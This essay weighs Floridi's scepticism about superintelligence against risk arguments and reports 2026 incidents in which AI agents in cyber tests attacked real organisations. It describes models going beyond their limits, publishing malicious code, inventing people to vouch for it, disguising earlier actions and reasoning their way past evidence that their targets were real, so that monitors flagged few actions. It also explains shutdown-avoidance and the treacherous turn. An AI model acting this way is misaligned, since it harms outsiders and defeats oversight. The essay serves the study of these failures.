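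A colleague of Floridi's once argued that people had wrongly thought flying impossible, so they might be wrong about superintelligence too. Floridi answered that the same reasoning would support a belief in human immortality. He is right that past surprises don't make any particular new one likely, but they do count against confident denials. *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who recalls Ernest Rutherford's confident claim that nobody would ever feasibly extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Rutherford had good evidence about the methods he knew but much less about others.

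### Trees, turkeys and zeros

Floridi also argues that progress in AI, however impressive, does not lead towards superintelligence. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) compares this progress to climbing a tree, which is the end of a journey and not a step towards the moon. (He later credited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus with the comparison.) He writes that his robot vacuum cleaner will clean better and better but will never book itself a holiday with his credit card.

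The tree comparison holds for narrow machines, since a stronger chess program is no closer to translating Italian. Language models are different because one method works across many tasks. Floridi's own list in ISSNAF of what AI does without understanding includes diagnosis, writing sonnets and drafting a holiday budget. If AI's abilities keep growing, the comparison needs some account of where they will stop.

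Floridi also argues that growth that looks exponential often turns out to be sigmoid, following an S-shaped curve that levels off. He cites a joke from *The Economist* that since the average turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds by 2014, at that rate turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000.

This is true, but the early part of such a curve says very little about its ceiling. If capability starts at 1 and has a ceiling of *L*, one standard sigmoid is

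*f*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + (*L* − 1)e^(−*kt*)).

Early in their growth, few measurements would distinguish a curve with a ceiling of 100 from one with a ceiling of 10,000. When unlimited growth would have reached 5, the two curves stand at 4.8 and 5.0. When it would have reached 1,000, they stand at 91 and 909. Farmers know roughly how much weight a bird's legs can support. Nobody has found a comparable reason for machine skill to level off at human level, and in chess it has passed that level.

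Recent measurements don't show a plateau either. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) records its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A sigmoid can steepen before it flattens, so Floridi may still be right that AI progress follows one.

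His argument about zeros is weaker. He wrote in 2022 that current and foreseeable technology has "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and he argues that adding any number of zeros still gives zero. This holds if intelligence means understanding and machines have none. But machines' performance was never zero, and performance is what keeps rising.

The best of these arguments, and the one that gets the least attention, is Floridi's claim that machines succeed because people have "enveloped" the world, or rebuilt it to suit them. Carmakers, for example, build factories in which a robot can't go far wrong. If AI in general depends on such preparation, its success in prepared settings tells us little about how it would do in unprepared ones, which a machine would have to cope with to take over the world. Unlike the zeros, this argument gives us a prediction, which is that AI should do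 best where the task is well defined and a machine can check the answer.

### Skill without understanding

Risk-first writers mostly reply that they never used "intelligence" to mean understanding. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the word for something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Neither definition mentions consciousness or meaning.

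Floridi wrote in 2022 that machines "can do more and more things better than us without thinking", and offered this as a reason not to fear superintelligence. By Bostrom's and Russell's definitions, however, he was describing machines becoming more intelligent. Good's argument is also unaffected if "ultraintelligent" is replaced with "better than anyone at every intellectual task", because none of its steps requires the machine to understand what it is doing.

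A skilful machine is a danger only if it does something people don't want. To argue that it might, risk-first writers rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals call for the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the case in 2008, and Bostrom later named the claim. Whatever a system's goal, it will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it has more money, materials or computing power. A bigger data centre could help a system whose goal is to cure malaria as well as one whose goal is to win at chess.

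Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. If it ignores the switch, it succeeds 90% of the time. If it disables the switch first, and the delay lowers its chance of success by one percentage point, it succeeds 99% of the time. A program that picks the action with the better success rate will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death and doesn't understand what coffee is.

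Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a system powerful enough to overcome all opposition. As Simeone recounts, Bostrom thinks such a system would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit, and that people might die out simply because its building projects destroyed their habitat. It might also cooperate until it was strong enough to strike, which he calls the treacherous turn. He doesn't claim that any of this must happen.

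The instrumental convergence argument applies only to systems that plan ahead, model the world well enough to include their own off switch, and can act to prevent its use. A chess program doesn't resist being closed, because its model of the game doesn't include the window it runs in. A system with a modest goal and a deadline also has little use for extra resources such as a second data centre. Designers can penalise a system for touching its off switch, and a large enough penalty will stop it from doing so, but it may instead lock the door to keep people away from the switch. Russell would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they treat someone reaching for the switch as evidence that they are making a mistake.

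None of these limits concerns understanding. The chess program on Floridi's phone takes account of threats to its king without understanding what a king is. He would have to explain how it does so if he argued that a machine can't take account of its own off switch without understanding what a switch is.

### How much of this is about words

Floridi anticipated part of this reply. A short BBC film about his ideas ended by treating "better at accomplishing tasks" as "better at thinking", and he has complained about it ever since. In 2022 he wrote that if someone defines thinking as doing tasks better by processing more data, "then we are having a linguistic debate".

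Floridi agrees that people have lost their place at the centre of "smart agency", and he counts this as a revolution on the scale of those begun by Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. That belief puts him closer to I. J. Good than his jokes about vampires and tinfoil hats suggest.

The choice of word still has some consequences, because people who call a machine intelligent may trust it too much or blame it for what its owners did. But it cannot settle the factual questions of whether machines will come to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work or only at much of it, whether they will become good at designing their successors, and whether their skill will hold up in environments that have not been adapted for them.

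### Floridi and Bostrom as storytellers

Simeone draws on literature and history to compare Floridi with Bostrom, and finds that they tell different kinds of story. Floridi resembles the geologists who held that nature makes no leaps, while Bostrom leaves room for sudden catastrophe, including a case in which a machine deposes humanity "over the course of an hour or two". The harms that concern Floridi are closer to what the critic Rob Nixon calls slow violence, which builds up gradually and out of sight. Such harms make poorer headlines than an explosion does. Simeone's example is biased search suggestions, whose victims nobody counts.

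Simeone also finds two principles of bioethics in the dispute, with Floridi giving priority to beneficence and Bostrom to non-maleficence. They would therefore spend an extra hour of work differently. Bostrom recommends problems where a little more effort makes a large difference, and he doubts that a few more people working on world peace would bring it any closer. On Simeone's reading, Floridi would put the effort into AI for the common good, because it addresses suffering that is happening now.

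This explains why each man's picture grips some readers and not others, but it doesn't show which picture is accurate, because a story can be gripping whether or not it is true. Simeone also goes too far in saying that logical possibility is enough for Bostrom. She quotes his remark that "refusing to offer probabilistic predictions would not make the epistemic problem go away", and a person who offers probabilities is relying on more than logical possibility.

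More interestingly, she finds that both dislike *Terminator* imagery and think AI's steady progress deserves close attention. In a 2015 afterword, Bostrom denied that an intelligence explosion was imminent and pointed instead to the money and talent flowing into the field. Their dispute is therefore partly about where steady progress would lead next, and several years of that progress have now passed.

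### The Turing test

In 2016 Floridi reported "no progress" on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His evidence came from the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the test. In 2015 a judge told the program that won that year's consolation prize that a car wouldn't fit into a parking space because "it" was too small, and asked what "it" was. The program replied, "I'm not a walking encyclopaedia, you know."

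Floridi had already offered a bet that no program would win the competition's gold medal before 16 July 2018, promising to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if one did. He took the deadline from a forecast by Google's Eric Schmidt, and he won the bet. In 2022 he wrote that no AI had yet cleared this "really, very low bar", and that programs kept failing in the same way, using tricks from the 1960s.

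Three years later, programs were passing the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The researchers told some of the models to adopt the persona of a particular kind of human, and included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison.

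| Program | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Turing predicted in 1950 that machines would one day play the imitation game well enough that an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Judges were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 without its persona and 27% of the time with it. They would be right 50% of the time if they couldn't tell the program from a person, so with the persona, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human.

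The test lasted only five minutes, the judges were not experts, and the persona made a large difference. Floridi also never said that passing would prove intelligence. He compares the test to a driving test, which shows that those who fail are unsafe but not that those who pass are safe. So the result does not affect his view of understanding, but it does overturn his claim about what programs could do, which he had repeated only three years earlier. Schmidt's prediction was also off by about seven years.

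### The mathematics of 2026

Floridi (2023) wrote in the magazine *Letras Libres* that large language models neither reason nor understand, and that they are not a step towards any science-fiction AI. At the time, the models often failed at simple sums.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the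 Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Anyone who still says that these systems don't reason must be using "reason" to mean something that isn't needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Floridi does use the word in a sense like this, so he can keep making the claim without contradiction, but readers can no longer infer anything from it about what the systems can do.

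Mathematics is also about as enveloped as a task can be, since problems are stated exactly and a machine can check the answers. If Floridi is right about prepared settings, AI should excel there first, so tasks that are less precisely defined are a better test of his argument. One candidate is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. In March 2026 people could solve all of them, while leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Each puzzle is still a small closed world, but nobody had rebuilt the puzzles to suit the model.

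Good's argument depends on machines being able to design better machines, and the evidence that they can is mixed. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Inventing algorithms is close to what AI researchers do. But Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated these results. Newer models did better, but they had already learned of the human method, so their results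 are not a fair comparison.

The third step of Good's argument remains unproven. AI helps to improve AI, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so without people, let alone that each round of improvement makes the next one easier.

Floridi's main claims about capability have fared differently from one another:

| Floridi's claim | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AI has passed the Turing test (2022) | Overtaken in 2025 |
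| Nothing in computer science makes superintelligence "even remotely plausible" (2022) | Overtaken by the results of 2026 |
| Language models are not a step towards science-fiction AI (2023) | Doubtful, since the same line of systems now does mathematics that defeated everyone |
| Superintelligence will come "not now, not never" (2022) | Right about "now"; the evidence no longer supports "never" |
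| Machines will do more and more tasks, some of them beyond our abilities (2022) | Correct |

The entries in the table neither support nor refute his thesis that machines do all this without understanding, because a system can produce a valid proof whether or not it understands the proof.

### Floridi's replies in 2026

In September, Floridi told ISSNAF that promises of a panacea and warnings of apocalypse "work as allies", though they look like opposites, because both rest on the assumption that AI is an intelligence and will end up surpassing people. He said he had made the same point in a newspaper column in February 2020 and had not changed his mind. The Spanish translation of his latest book is titled *Esto no es inteligencia*, or "This is not intelligence" (Floridi, 2026).

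In a later interview with the journalist Patricia Fernández de Lis, Floridi describes the theory of an AI apocalypse as the sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. In the Portuguese version, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (Garcia, 2026), he also calls the change AI represents "surprising" but insists that nobody call it intelligence.

The remark about allies has some merit, since a company that warns of its product's terrible power is also advertising that power. But a warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it, as locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary. Their interests can be a reason to check the claim more carefully, but they don't settle whether it is true. The charge also fits some believers poorly, since the people who want to ban superintelligence are not trying to sell it.

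The two sides' shared assumption about machines surpassing humans looks less foolish than it did in 2020. Floridi can still reject it if "surpassing" means understanding more than humans do, rather than outperforming them. He has accepted since at least 2015 that machines outperform humans at chess, and he now lists advanced mathematics among the things machines do.

Floridi's most recent remarks may be the easiest for a risk-first writer to accept. In November, according to Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa* (2026), he said that there is a "good fear" of AI, which people ought to have towards an extremely powerful tool. He said the real worries are who controls what, data, and the effect on the environment. *Against racing to AGI* also raises the problem of control, warning that a small group could use an obedient system to dominate everyone else. This could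 happen even if the system understood nothing.

### What forecasters expect

Floridi also told ISSNAF that "predictions that carry dates can be checked", referring to people who had announced the imminent end of work. In 2015 he had teased Singularitarians for choosing dates close enough to worry people but too distant for anyone to be around to prove them wrong.

Some current forecasts are much nearer than that. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reports in *'It's Soon'* (2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto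 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

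These forecasts are about different things, and a system that matches an ordinary person at most mental tasks would not be superintelligent. The forecasters also have reputations, and in some cases fortunes, tied to AI. Floridi advised in 2022 that people with "abundant financial reasons" to say yes are the last ones to ask whether something is possible.

That advice has not worked well for forecasters lately. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, AI experts had expected too little, and the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting world events) were furthest off. Eighteen months is a short record, though, and accurate predictions about revenue and test scores don't show that a forecaster is right about superintelligence.

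Still, even Erdil, the cautious one here, gives a one-in-five chance that Good's intelligence explosion will have happened by the end of 2028. That is far more likely than anyone considers Russell's teapot to be. Floridi has agreed since 2015 that people would be in deep trouble if superintelligence came. To justify leaving it off the agenda, he therefore needs a reason to think that Erdil's estimate is far too high, and the argument that the machines won't understand what they are doing doesn't provide one.

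## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those organisations. Whether AI can cause harm that nobody wanted therefore no longer depends on forecasts, unlike whether superintelligence is coming.

### HAL and "humanity at large"

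In the full title of his 2015 essay on Singularitarians, Floridi says the problem with AI is H.A.L., or "humanity at large", a joke about HAL, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. On this view, machines do damage because people design them badly, use them for bad ends, trust them too much or fail to supervise them. This fits his rule that people can delegate a task but not the responsibility for it. The rule is useful in practice because a company that could blame its software would have less reason to be careful.

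Risk-first writers think Floridi leaves out harm from misalignment. Unlike misuse, misalignment doesn't require anyone to want the harm, because training can give a system unintended aims even if its developers mean well.

Suppose a model practises finding a hidden file in a sealed network and earns a point each time it succeeds. It could learn to search the network it has been given, or to search anything it can reach. Both habits earn the same points in a sealed network, so the developers can't tell from the score which one the model has learned. They may find out only when someone leaves a connection open. If some of the practice networks aren't fully sealed, searching anything within reach earns more points, so training favours that habit.

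### Five incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in tests that the same outside firm had built. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the public versions, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work.

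The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately allowed internet access in its own July exercise, which it ran 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

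| Model and tester | Problem with the test | What the model did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | Accidental internet access | Published malicious software in a public repository | 15 outside machines installed it, and the model entered a security company's live database |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Accidental internet access, and a fictional target that shared its name with a real company | Attacked the real company | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
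| Unreleased research model, Anthropic | Accidental internet access, and a target machine that shut down after 24 hours | Attacked neighbouring systems until it recognised a real company's name | It got into one outside system |
| Early version of Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Accidental internet access, and no way to abandon the task | Broke into outside systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
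| Mythos 5, AISI | Deliberate internet access without purpose-built monitoring | Submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it | A human maintainer refused the code |

The known harm was limited. Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to check it, and the repository removed the package within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs "impacted real people and organizations". AISI also admits that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agents' attempts from succeeding.

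*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's detailed study of its own case, cites similar incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping these cases together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. He says, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

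### Human error in the set-up

Martin's remark supports Floridi's view, and so did Anthropic's first account. In July the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. According to TechSpot, Anthropic later blamed a "failure of operational security" but also conceded that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

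People made many mistakes. Anthropic gave the models false information about their surroundings and didn't say which systems were in scope. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear solvable only if the agent went beyond its intended limits. AISI also hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. Anthropic believes none of its own incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

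The Opus 4.7 case looks most like a mistake by the testers. If a client hires someone to test the locks on a house and gives the wrong address, the client is mainly to blame for the break-in. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, when it should have checked. But when Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

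A better-designed test might also have stopped the research model. Anthropic replayed that run with a new instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of its target disappearing.

### Evidence that the models misbehaved

Mythos 5 is harder to excuse because it treated evidence that it had entered a real system as part of a test. In its chain of thought, the text these models write to work through what to do next before acting, it repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Words such as "reasoning" refer here to that text and don't imply that the model understands anything.

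Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases.

Some of that gap is reasonable, because the copies hadn't seen Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. But the model's confidence should have fallen as evidence accumulated. Suppose the statement justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new clue is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent clues, the odds are 99 to 128 (2⁷), so the surroundings are more likely real than simulated. Actual clues are not fully independent, since a simulation good enough to fake one might fake several, but they should still lower the model's confidence.

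Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged it in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did.

If the model had only been mistaken, better evidence should have changed its behaviour. Anthropic tested this by replaying the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as it had before. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated system to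 use instead.

AISI's researchers found a similar gap between what the model wrote and what it did. On long tasks, a model relies on a summary of its earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, indicating that the software maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model stopped in 22 of 25 replays.

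They also collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One cited the date, 2026, as evidence, although that was the correct date. Another was that no responsible designer would make the model attack a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This is circular, because it assumes that attacking him was the intended solution. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that he was real. Random errors would be unlikely to favour continuing the task so consistently, and the researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning".

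The UK AISI incident also included conduct that Anthropic did not find in its own four cases. UK AISI reports that when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Faulty prompts can't explain all of this, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

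### How much depends on the model

To see whether other models would do the same, AISI tested eight in 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. All eight faced the same scenarios, so set-up alone can't explain such large differences.

The low scores are hard to interpret, however. Newer Claude models more often suspected an alignment test, and may have behaved well for that reason. According to its chain of thought, GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if the job were easier. GPT-6 Astra's high score may overstate its willingness to attack real targets, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its results were fabricated.

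The best evidence on causes comes from Anthropic's own training. Some early practice tasks were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded a model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. There were weak signs that the tasks made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

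Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued the training with a wider range of alignment tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The company did not find a single root cause. If the training tasks had been steadily rewarding biased reasoning, its rate would have risen during training, but it didn't.

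This history supports both sides in part. The misconduct was a property of the model, since a copy with different training reasoned better in the same scenarios. But people chose the training, partly because they preferred a more convenient product, which is a strong example of Floridi's "humanity at large". An earlier UK AISI analysis also supports him. Every model it covered sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests, but more capable models didn't cheat more often. AISI concluded that training techniques make a substantial difference, which would mean developers can do something about the problem.

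Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. A developer can take reasonable care and still release a model that attacks strangers, even if it is fair in hindsight to call the result bad design.

### Who answers for it

The incidents don't make Mythos 5 responsible in Floridi's sense. It can't pay compensation or lose a licence, and blaming it would excuse several organisations. Anthropic trained the model, an outside firm built the tests that exposed real companies to it, and AISI decided to allow internet access without adequate monitoring. A court might struggle to divide the blame among them, but it would have no reason to assign any to the software.

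Keeping people responsible for AI systems works only if they can find out what those systems are doing, and the models' written reasoning made that harder. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought described everything as a simulation. With that text removed, it flagged about 50%. Since a model's explanation of its own behaviour can mislead the people who have to answer for it, explicability, Floridi's fifth principle, requires some check on what a system does as well as on the reasons it gives.

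### Harm without understanding

Floridi does not appear to have commented publicly on these incidents, though he gave interviews in the months after the first disclosures. He would probably object to the phrase "motivated reasoning", which suggests a mind deceiving itself. His account of AI as agency without intelligence offers another explanation. If Mythos 5 understands nothing, it can produce "this would harm a real person" as a suitable answer to a question without any grasp of harm that could hold it back when it returns to the task.

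This explanation fits the gap between the model's answers and its actions rather well. Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal workings weakly suggest a different explanation: Mythos 5 sometimes registered signs that the situation was real but left them out of its chain of thought. But these tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

Whether or not Floridi is right that machines lack understanding, the incidents show that this lack should not reassure us. If he is right, a system with no understanding broke into a company's database and tried to deceive a stranger, against the wishes of the people who built it. Lack of understanding might make such a system more dangerous, because it could not tell when an instruction had stopped making sense. A person doing the same exercise would probably have wondered why it required money. Mythos 5 looked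 for money to pay for something its plan needed, which is a small example of instrumental convergence.

In these incidents, the models used unacceptable means to an end that people had given them, which is a milder failure than the power-seeking that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases of any goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents don't show that superintelligence is near or that these models have ambitions of their own. People could also stop the models, and in the worst of AISI's cases one maintainer did so by reading the code carefully.

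It is also unclear how often such incidents happen outside tests. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. But Anthropic's alignment researchers describe at least one milder case. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting tool, rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

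For now, both readings of the incidents support much the same precautions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Floridi would presumably agree, since building a secure test is a human responsibility. But containment gets harder as models become better at finding ways out, and Anthropic doesn't expect it to be enough. Anthropic says alignment and security need to mature faster than capabilities, and gives this as one reason for supporting a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development.

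## Proposals to pause advanced AI or ban superintelligence

Some risk-first campaigners have asked developers and governments to pause training of the largest models or to ban superintelligence. Floridi opposes slowing AI because delay also does harm. A rough calculation can compare that harm with the risk a delay might avert.

### What each proposal would stop

The table covers an open letter, a public statement and a bill in the US Congress. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

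| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the period, which developers were to spend agreeing on shared safety rules |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No fixed period | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
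| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026: the ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or systems with certain warning signs | Permanently | Only a new law |
| The same bill: the pause | Work on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more | No fixed period | A new federal department has its full staff and has set clear rules |

The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" (quoted in Murray, 2023). According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the proposed pause would not have stopped all AI research or applied to systems already on the market. More than 1,000 people from industry and science signed the letter, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. If developers refused to pause, the signatories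 wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" (quoted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office). The leading developers did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, within four months of the letter's publication.

By October 2025 the institute had changed both the target and the timetable. Its statement sets no limit on the size of models and no date for lifting the prohibition, which would end only when the two conditions are met. Neither condition is precise. AI researchers have disagreed for years about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and the statement does not specify who would judge when they have reached a consensus. The prohibition could therefore last indefinitely.

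Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have gone further and drafted a bill. They announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office. Their main evidence was that summer's incidents. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet during a test, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The agents hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors also quoted promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to halt or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards, and said the bill would hold the companies to those promises.

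Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and its approval to deploy an advanced system.

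Congress has not passed the bill, which is unlikely to pass while Republicans control both chambers, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar said that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

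### Which existing systems the bill would catch

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the bill may cover more than he suggests. Besides superintelligence, it would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six traits it lists include the capacity to automate AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

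Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the leading models people use today. Nobody could develop, fund, possess or deploy a system with even one of the traits, and the sponsors themselves say that current models can hack into computers and automate research on smarter AI. The argument looks right, since Mythos 5 invented people to vouch for its malicious code in the UK AISI exercise, which is deception in the ordinary sense.

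The sponsors drafted the bill broadly because a law that applied only after a system had surpassed people would apply too late. Lawmakers therefore need earlier warning signs, but useful general-purpose models now show the same signs. Sanders and Casar also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. This might let a developer keep the rest of a model, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove an ability such as deception.

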